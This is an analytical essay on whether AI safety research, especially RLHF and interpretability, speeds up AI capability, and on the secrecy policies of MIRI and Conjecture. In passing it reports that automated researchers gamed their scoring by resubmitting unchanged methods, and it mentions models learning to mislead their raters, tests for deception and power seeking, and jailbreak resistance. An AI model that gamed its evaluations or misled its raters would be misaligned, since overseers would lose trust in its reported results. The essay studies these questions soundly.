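Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always evaluate consequences and an AI might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to dismissed the approach because they thought human evaluations were too expensive. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection, so that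 people would start on the harder problems.

He still believed in 2023 that the early work had been worth doing. Researchers can test their concerns about a basic method only after somebody has built it, and few people will take a speculative problem with RLHF seriously while AI systems fail in ways that RLHF would fix. More ambitious proposals also use the same components. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, but developers still have to train them on expensive human judgements.

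Christiano also guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought the effect was small because RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue at the time. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other improvised fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He also thought that somebody else would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable.

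He had another argument against slowing AI by leaving it unhelpful. People would underestimate what the systems could do, spend less on them for a while, and then scale them up faster from a lower base. He thought most of the useful safety work would happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems, so an early delay would gain little. He compared the strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones.

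Some critics thought RLHF would hide problems by training away their visible symptoms. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic failures, such as models learning to mislead the people who rate them. He also doubted that companies without RLHF would look for a deeper fix, because they could use cruder ones.

His argument is weakest on the value of having done the work early, and he partly conceded this when a reader pressed him. He said the most compelling argument against his impact was that most of the research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate to show interesting results at a model size that turned out to be about a hundred times too small. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on other things until somebody else developed RLHF.

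### The argument over ChatGPT

The most persistent critic in the comments thought ChatGPT had refuted the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. He believed RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion in extra AI investment. He also doubted that others would soon have developed RLHF, because the only other company he knew of that had set it up was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

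Christiano replied that ChatGPT didn't have the obstacles that kept most people from trying GPT-3. It talked directly to the public and was easy to access, and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. The underlying model was also better than GPT-3. He expected a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have caused about the same excitement. His critic answered that good conversations are hard to produce in quantity, and that imitation gives developers less control over what a chatbot says. Controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

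About 73% of the time, contractors in the InstructGPT experiments preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only to imitate good answers. "Nearly as well" therefore overstates how well imitation works, though a preference rate can't show whether the public would have ignored the weaker model. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 gives only limited evidence on that question, because OpenAI may have changed other things between them. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so it can't show how the public would have received a model trained without them.

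Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to show how a chatbot would perform without RLHF. It behaved erratically after its launch in early 2023, and the critic argued that it was not a viable product without RLHF. He relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF. A reader who accepted the guess thought Microsoft had also done the imitation training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Another commenter offered Character.AI as a counterexample, whose chatbots impressed people even though the company seemed to train them mainly on role-play dialogue, but he admitted that it might have used RLHF as well.

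Christiano and the critic came closer on the size of the effect. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano found that plausible. (Another reader thought the total was much too high. If so, the same $10 billion would be a larger share.) They still disagreed about how much time it cost:

| Who estimated it | What the estimate covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
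|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The critic's figure is higher partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards highly capable AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figures imply that RLHF brought highly capable AI at least four to eight weeks closer. All of these numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, RLHF needed to bring safety knowledge forward by only a few months to narrow the gap between unsafe and safe AI.

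The critic worried less about the number of weeks than about ChatGPT drawing Microsoft and Google into the race. He considered them less careful than the existing AI laboratories and expected them to make regulation harder. A reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and that startling products might make the public more willing to support regulation. The critic's concern is more serious, because additional competitors can increase the danger even if the gap shrinks.

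Another commenter argued that Christiano's defence faced a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work did no good, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most research makes things happen sooner rather than determining whether they happen at all, so one has to weigh the harm of speeding things up against the benefit. This reply is sound, but if others would have developed RLHF anyway, that reduces the benefit of the work as well as the harm.

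### What has changed since 2023

The criticism has become broader. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argued that practical alignment work speeds up AI because it makes systems more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He admired Christiano's willingness to examine his own work but thought Christiano had only partly faced its consequences. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) questioned alignment as a goal, arguing that even a perfectly obedient AI could help somebody design a pandemic and that developers can easily reuse the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones.

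This objection doesn't depend on how many weeks sooner powerful AI will arrive because of RLHF. If the main danger is what people will do with powerful AI, making AI obedient adds little safety to offset any acceleration. Nielsen considered the reply that governments can guard against misuse in other ways, for instance by controlling the equipment for making viruses. He expected such measures to work in the short term but feared that AI would eventually advance too quickly for institutions to adapt. Someone who worries more about AI systems escaping human control has reason to value RLHF more than Nielsen does, provided it still works on very capable systems.

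Developers now use this method alongside several others. Direct preference optimization, which *InstructionCP* (2024) describes along with related methods, trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. When a program can check the answer, developers often drop human preferences and instead reward the model for reaching the known solution to a mathematics problem or writing code that passes its tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned long chains of reasoning this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that replacing the reward model with a check removes a component that the system could game, although a model can still exploit badly written tests.

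Programs can't check the answers to many requests, such as a request for tactful advice. For these, developers still use learned rewards, or they give another language model a list of criteria and combine its verdicts into a score, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes combining checkable rewards with a reward model trained on preferences. The developers of another open model, *Rufus-Air* (2026), used RLHF for the last stage of training without collecting new human judgements. They took their prompts from a public dataset and downloaded a reward model that somebody else had released. These recipes show how cheap RLHF has become for developers outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though they don't reveal what those three companies do internally.

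RLHF may also have contributed to the newer training. Like InstructGPT's formula, the one in *DéjàQ* (2026) for learning from checkable answers combines a reward, in this case 1 or 0, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If experience with RLHF helped companies learn to apply reinforcement learning to language models, it also helped them build reasoning systems, and the estimates from 2023 would be too low. The similarity alone doesn't establish that RLHF helped, because reinforcement learning researchers had general-purpose algorithms before InstructGPT and might have applied them to mathematics and code without it.

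### When would ChatGPT have arrived otherwise?

Companies almost certainly adopted RLHF for commercial reasons. OpenAI announced when it put the method into its product and published how much it improved responses to customers' prompts, and other developers still use it. It is far less certain when a comparable chatbot would have appeared without the safety researchers.

Christiano thought OpenAI would have used RLHF anyway. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The critic didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up AI. The critic wanted an example of a company with no connection to Christiano's circle setting up RLHF, but by 2023 it was too late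 for a clean one because everyone had seen the papers and ChatGPT.

According to a commenter, by early 2022 Google had LaMDA, a conversational model trained without RLHF, so a rival already had much of the technology. Whether and when Google would have released such a model to the public was a business decision. It would have depended partly on how often the model's answers embarrassed the company, which RLHF helps to control.

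## Measuring which safety research also raises capability

The estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI were guesses about one method. Anyone choosing what to research or publish would like to measure how much safety research raises capability across the whole field. Three kinds of evidence are available: whether scores on safety tests rise with general ability, whether capability researchers report using a safety result, and how experts rate each area of research.

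### Safety scores and general ability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found the weighted sum that varied most from model to model, called the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score, from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

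They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, or 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them have ranks that differ by one, so Σ d² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

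A higher score always means a safer model in these results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
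| GCG | Resists one automated method of bypassing safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A company can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

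Two benchmarks for the same property can differ greatly in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. A lower Brier score is better, so the second model appears better calibrated even though it is only more accurate.

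### What a correlation leaves out

A high correlation doesn't show that safety research made any model more capable. Developers may have raised both safety and capability scores by training larger models on more data. TruthfulQA, for example, had an 83.1% correlation with the amount of computing used in training. To measure a safety method's direct effect on capability, researchers would have to apply it to one model and test that model before and after.

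The correlations are better evidence about the benefit of safety research than about its harm. If scores on a problem rise with capability, developers will probably reduce the problem as they build larger models, so research on it may produce safety knowledge only slightly sooner. Ren and colleagues therefore advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, and sycophancy is one of them. But a method that reduces sycophancy could have a large spillover, for instance by making a chatbot easier to sell.

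They did not cover transparency research, which tries to reveal how models work, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their figures for other areas are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% measured across 26 models is compatible with a true value from about 0% to 70%, and a correlation of 80% with a true value from about 60% to 90%. The high correlations are therefore much more reliable than the exact dividing line.

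Correlations can also change as models improve. Researchers built the ANLI benchmark from questions that fooled the best models of the time. It may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues recommended reassessing these correlations regularly, and today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested.

### From induction heads to H3

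Another way to find spillover is to look for capability papers that credit safety research. The best-known example begins with interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a neural network.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use components called attention heads to look back at earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same continuation will follow. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", these heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. The paper argues that they play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its input without further training.

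Later experiments support this, at least for small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance when all their induction heads were disabled. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but remained above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

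The H3 paper used induction heads to work out why state space models, a rival to the transformer, were worse at language. State space models carry information forward in a running summary, so they can process long texts with less computation than attention needs. Attention's computation grows with n², where n is the number of tokens, while a state space model's can grow with n log n. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the first by 100 and the second by about 13.

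*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), the paper that introduced H3, investigates the difference with two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it must remember several pairs and supply the partner of a given token. Small two-layer models got these scores:

| Method | Induction head task | Associative recall task |
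|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The designers built the H3 layer to solve both tasks, and they reported that this understanding also improved results on a real language benchmark. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about the chain, adds that Hyena, a later design, built on H3 and drew on the induction heads paper.

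A test from interpretability research helped H3's designers see which ability older models lacked, but they still had to invent a layer that had it. They might have noticed the problem without the induction heads paper, because associative recall was already a known task. However, the older models did fairly well on associative recall and very badly on the induction head task, so the second task made the weakness much more obvious.

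Whether this sped up AI is disputed. A commenter on the case study knew of no capability paper inspired by interpretability that had contributed to state-of-the-art models, and thought that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. They also warned that a single exception could have a very large effect, so a few failures prove little. Still, Mamba, a state space model from late 2023, adapted H3's design, and some developers have since combined Mamba layers with attention. But induction heads were only one influence on H3, which was only one influence on Mamba.

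Published acknowledgements give an incomplete count of such cases because companies often keep their designs secret. They can also overstate influence, since researchers may cite a famous paper that hardly affected their work. The count also depends on what qualifies as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that sustained study of attention mechanisms has led to numerous fundamental improvements, but the paper includes informal analyses based partly on intuition and trial and error. Many of these analyses would probably have happened without any safety research.

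### The argument over publishing interpretability

H3 was one reason for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a forum post that collected researchers' opinions. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms a network has learned. The post suggests that this research probably speeds up capability in proportion to how useful it is for alignment. If so, its small effect on capability so far may only mean that it doesn't work well yet.

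One contributor, who signed as Lucius, held the strongest version of this view. He thought proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performed about as well as GPT-2. He expected this understanding to bring massive capability gains, because developers had found current designs mostly by poorly informed guesswork. He wanted researchers to establish habits of secrecy before they needed them.

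Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that real success would probably help with both alignment and capability. But he wanted a large, thriving field that included academics, and he thought secrecy would hinder that. He thought it was worth asking whether a result would *directly* help a capability researcher, but trying to trace its indirect effects seemed to him too difficult and likely to paralyse people. Another contributor, Stephen Casper, pointed out that most existing techniques for making a network easier to understand also make it perform worse, so capability researchers have little reason to copy them.

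Far more people work on capability than on interpretability, and participants drew opposite conclusions from this. One argued that publishing helps safety more because it adds to the smaller field. Another, commenting on the case study, thought the larger field would exploit any useful insight first. Someone replied that if capability is easier to improve, there may already be many ways to improve it, so one more adds little, whereas if alignment is hard, a single workable method could be extremely valuable. This reply is persuasive about insights that have ready substitutes, but it doesn't cover a discovery that removes an obstacle nobody else knows how to remove.

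How much secrecy hurts interpretability research depends on what the researchers are trying to produce. A small group could keep one decisive insight to itself without losing much. Software for inspecting networks would suffer more, because it improves when thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. A commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who preferred a future in which capability arrives six months sooner but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily. James Payor replied that people could build an AI from well-understood parts and still not understand the AI.

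The post recommends deciding case by case, first showing a few trusted people any results with high potential to advance capabilities, and publishing the rest widely. This advice is hard to apply because, by the post's own reasoning, a few decisions will probably account for most of the impact. A researcher who has safely published five minor results has therefore learned very little about whether to publish a major one.

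### Ratings by research area

Benchmarks and citations can reveal spillover only after the research is done. Governments and funders have to decide earlier, so they need expert judgement. The Oxford-led study *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rated four areas in which countries such as the United States and China might work together.

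The areas were verification (methods for checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used), protocols (agreed safety procedures), infrastructure (shared computers and software), and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how safe they are). For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance AI capability worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to cause harm.

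| Area | Advances capability worldwide | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

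Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols were the easier areas for cooperation. Writing down existing knowledge as a protocol doesn't make AI more capable, and people can usually verify a claim about a system without improving it. But general-purpose software for safety experiments could also speed up capability research, though they thought the effect might be small because much similar software already exists.

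Evaluations received a higher rating for capability than verification because testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later wrote this instruction into the standing prompts of some reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability could also guide someone trying to create it.

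The separate ratings for worldwide and relative gains are useful because a spillover can cause harm through either. If both countries gain equally, neither falls behind, but unsafe AI may still arrive sooner everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues noted that this risk could be a reason not to do some research even without a foreign partner.

Their ratings are reasoned judgements, not based on a survey or measurement. They cite RLHF as an example of safety research that improves performance, but they rated neither RLHF nor interpretability, the areas at the centre of the spillover debate. They compared risks and did not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. They therefore made a rough judgement about c in the earlier model, but none about s.

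Whole research areas may be too broad to rate, since evaluations include both tests for biased language and tests of hacking skill. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends assessing individual alignment projects. It advises governments and foundations to favour projects that greatly reduce large-scale risks relative to how much they increase an AI's usefulness, partly because companies already have good reasons to fund useful work. It also suggests asking outside experts to review each project for ways it could backfire. Such reviews would catch differences that a rating for a whole area hides, but the experts would still have to predict how other people might use the results.

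### Automated safety researchers

These predictions are harder to make when safety research produces a tool for doing research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such a tool from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. They had it try to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking.

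For each fault, five copies of the automated researcher worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote the code, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and the automated researchers used the scores to choose their next experiments. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

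(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.25. The program took the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so shares of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1 give the cube root of their product, or about 0.22. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

For every fault, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was unequal because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Running the model cost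 about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the people received.

Chen and colleagues also tested each model's general ability before and after training, a comparison that the correlations in *Safetywashing* can't provide. They rejected a method if it clearly lowered performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they didn't count a gain in ability against it. Their tests also can't identify methods that, like RLHF, can make a product more attractive without raising its test scores.

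The same tool could probably speed up some capability research, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. Little in the basic procedure is specific to safety, and their code is public, so somebody could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics and leave the rest largely unchanged. The tool has already worked on an advanced model. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

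Capability researchers may not gain much from this publication. Short training runs on small models can't show everything that matters in a very large one, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build similar tools anyway. The larger concern is that automation in general will help capability more than safety. Chen and colleagues warned that alignment may improve more slowly because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each test of a remedy would take much longer than 30 minutes.

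*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks have no clear measure of success, and that on these, automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers might then believe they had aligned a system when they had not. Even the measurable tasks need supervision, since Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

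## Withholding results, or not doing the work

A researcher who can't tell whether a result would help unsafe AI can keep it secret until the answer is clearer. MIRI and the alignment company Conjecture both adopted such rules. Others would ask researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI, or have governments forbid some of the research.

### MIRI's rule

In 2018 MIRI adopted nondisclosure by default. Nate Soares explained that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Most research groups do the opposite and publish unless they have a reason not to.

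Soares didn't describe a formal procedure for these decisions. A commenter who defended the rule thought it needed little bureaucracy, because the people on a project could publish a result if they all thought it should obviously be public. But the commenter expected many people in machine learning to call results obviously safe without enough evidence, since the field rewards publishing.

MIRI adopted the rule partly because it could not predict which insights would later help capability research. Soares also thought that this uncertainty was harming the research. Researchers who expected to publish shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and he suspected that those included most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. The institute tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long and irritating process. Researchers,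 including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there. Under the rule, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later, before making it public.

Soares also expected secrecy to have a smaller benefit, which was to help people concentrate, because they would spend less time explaining and defending their work to a wide audience. He compared MIRI to start-up founders who prefer to work out of public view.

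Soares's last reason was that outsiders would lose little. He thought MIRI's research was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notes on electromagnetism, hundreds of pages of intuitions that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares also often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the purpose.

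Secrecy could have been worthwhile for its benefits to focus and free discussion, even if publishing MIRI's results would have done no harm. Soares expected it to speed up the research considerably overall. He based this on what MIRI's researchers said about their own thinking, which is weak evidence of how much they would produce.

He also expected substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
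- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less criticism and fewer ideas from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and strain relationships.

MIRI planned to work hard on the recruitment problem. Soares wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down, since few of them seemed to use MIRI's ideas, and he thought the institute would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full. He also pointed out that delaying a result would leave others less time to build on it and make it more likely that somebody would waste effort rediscovering it. MIRI hadn't adopted the rule years earlier because it relied more on outreach then and was more constrained by funding.

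### How the secret research ended

Two years later, MIRI (2020) reported that the secret research had gone badly. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, an attempt to find new foundations for AI to replace gradient descent, had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought highly capable AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began looking for a new approach. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default, although it published some theoretical work.

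Secrecy may have contributed to MIRI's failure, but the project would probably have failed in public too, because it was an attempt to replace the standard way of training AI. Soares did not know whether he and his colleagues had carried out the project badly, whether the problem was too difficult, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Outside critics might have helped correct poor execution or a wrong theory, just as readers found serious problems with Dewey's value learner once it was public. They could have done little if the problem was too difficult.

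The failure doesn't show that secrecy was pointless either, because a project can fail to make AI safe and still produce ideas that make AI more capable. But if MIRI learned why its approach didn't work, publishing the reasons might save another group from repeating the same mistakes for several years.

The predicted difficulty of raising money while withholding results seems to have been manageable for MIRI. By the time of its 2020 update, it had received about $6.4 million that year and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. However, $4.38 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. A large funder may be able to ask for a private explanation of the work, but that is little help to an organisation that relies on thousands of small donations.

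It is much harder to find out whether the rule prevented any harm. An outsider would need to see the secret results and estimate what capability researchers would have done with them, and MIRI couldn't allow this in public without giving up the secrecy. Its own staff could only guess, since the people who might have misused the results never saw them. Machine learning researchers ignored logical induction, which suggests that MIRI could be too cautious. But MIRI chose to release that result, so the ones it kept back may have been more dangerous.

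### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more precise about who may know what. It covers only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI, and it sorts every project into one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How a project moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only the people on a written list | Every project member and the company's coordinator must agree |
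| Private | Certain groups, such as the whole company or another safety organisation | Every project member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

The coordinator, Conjecture's head Connor Leahy, knew about every secret and private project. Employees could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. A project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI began as secret. People on a secret project could propose telling someone new, but Leahy could veto the choice. Conjecture would fire anyone, including senior managers, who intentionally leaked a secret, but would normally forgive honest mistakes so that employees would report them quickly.

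Conjecture gave five examples of dangerous information. The first three were code, techniques and theories that make neural networks train faster. Employees were also not to reveal that the company had used a *published* technique to train networks faster, or even that it was interested in using one. Thousands of techniques appear in the literature, and knowing which of them a capable team takes seriously helps a competitor.

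The policy relies on some simple arithmetic. If each person has probability p of keeping all of the company's secrets, the probability that n people all do so is:

pⁿ

If 30 people act independently and each has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, all 30 will do so only about 21% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all 30 will do so about 74% of the time.

Suppose that Conjecture divides the 30 people into six teams of five, and each team knows only its own secret. With p at 95%, each secret has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of staying safe. The chance that all six stay safe is still 21%, because all 30 people have to keep quiet. Dividing people into teams doesn't make a leak less likely in this example, but a single leak exposes one project instead of six.

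The divisions also cause problems. Conjecture recognised that people do better alignment research when they can ask many others about their work, and that managers need to share information to avoid duplicated projects. Readers of the policy pointed out others. A coordinator who was slow to answer requests could delay every project. Every member had to agree before a secret became less restricted, so the secrets known to the most people would be the hardest to release. One reader wanted rules for deciding which ideas are dangerous, but found only the five examples and the judgement of the people in charge. Another asked for a report after six months on how the policy was working, but noted that writing one might leak information.

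### The call to stop publishing

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued in an online post that nearly everyone should stop publishing ideas about AI. Her advice was for the whole field, including people with no organisation to share ideas with, whereas MIRI and Conjecture were deciding what to do with their own results.

Leake thought that almost any idea about AI could be dangerous and that people rarely know in advance which ones will help. Far more people are trying to build highly capable AI than to make it safe, and they have much more money and an easier task. An idea useful to both groups will therefore tend to help the capability researchers finish first. Leake added that safety researchers may be better at working out what they need for themselves, in which case they gain less from reading one another's work. In terms of the earlier model, she believed that c is larger than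 s for nearly everything safety researchers publish.

She thought that even small contributions could do harm, since many of them add up. She also thought that discussing an idea could be unsafe even if it was already public, because discussion draws more attention to it. Conjecture hid its interest in published techniques for the same reason.

Leake wanted trusted alignment researchers to exchange ideas in private, but admitted that they had no good system for doing so. Until they did, she advised people to keep their ideas to themselves, and to stop thinking about AI if they found that too difficult. She made exceptions for research on which goals an AI should have, and for decision theory. But Wei Dai had mostly given up decision theory as too risky. Since two people who both favour caution disagreed about this topic, a list of forbidden topics will be hard to agree on.

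The replies to her post were mostly critical. One reader said that people can't do their best thinking in conditions of "paranoid secrecy". This appears to contradict the reports from MIRI's closed rooms, but MIRI's researchers could discuss anything with one another, while a student who follows Leake's advice may have nobody to talk to.

Like Bostrom, another critic thought that safety research depends more on outside criticism than capability research does. For example, someone with a theory about how AI systems might deceive people often has no experiment to test it and relies on other researchers to find its mistakes. Secrecy would therefore slow safety research more than capability research.

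Several readers doubted that the average idea is worth hiding. According to one, capability researchers already have more ideas than they can try, and ignore most suggestions that lack strong experimental evidence or a famous supporter. They need to know which ideas work. This is a good argument for publishing speculation, but it doesn't apply to a tested method with code.

Another reply was that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one. Even if all the safety researchers switched to capability research, they would speed it up by less than 10%, assuming they are about as productive as the people already doing it. If secrecy halved the speed of safety research, that loss would be much larger than the gain from avoiding this speedup.

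Even a small slowdown in safety research can make secrecy worse than publishing. In the earlier example, unsafe AI is 20 years away and safety knowledge is 26 years away. Suppose that publishing all safety research makes capability research 10% faster. Unsafe AI then arrives in 20 / 1.1, or about 18.2 years, and the gap grows from six years to 7.8. If researchers instead keep everything secret, and safety research runs at a fraction x of its former speed, unsafe AI arrives in year 20 and safety knowledge in year 26 / x. The two policies produce the same gap when x is about 0.935. Secrecy is therefore worse if it slows safety research by more than about 6.5%, even on the extreme assumption that all safety research also counts fully as capability research.

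Leake answered with the example of RLHF, which she thought had helped OpenAI turn a strange text predictor into a useful product. If a few safety results contribute far more to capability than their share of the research suggests, an argument based on headcounts can't rule out large harm. Her critic doubted that RLHF had contributed that much, for the reasons Christiano gave. But even if Leake was right, RLHF is a better reason to withhold a few commercially valuable methods than to withhold everything.

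The disagreement depends heavily on how useful people think current safety research is. One of the most thorough critics said he would agree that people should stop if he thought existing alignment work did nothing for alignment. Leake was much closer to believing that than the critic was. Someone who thinks the research is useless sees no benefit that could justify any spillover.

Her proposal also needs a way for secret results to reach the people who build advanced AI. Soares accepted that MIRI's findings would eventually have to influence how others build it. If only a small circle knows about a safety method, the probability that developers use it (q in the earlier model) is zero unless the circle builds the AI itself or shares the method. Secrecy also makes it hard to involve academics, who, as another critic noted, had helped persuade governments to take the risks seriously.

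### Forbidding some research

One person who stops working on a dangerous topic may achieve little if others continue, but a law could bind everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would restrict both the training of AI systems and the research behind it. They belong to the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which once tried to solve AI safety problems in secret and was now proposing that governments restrict other people's work.

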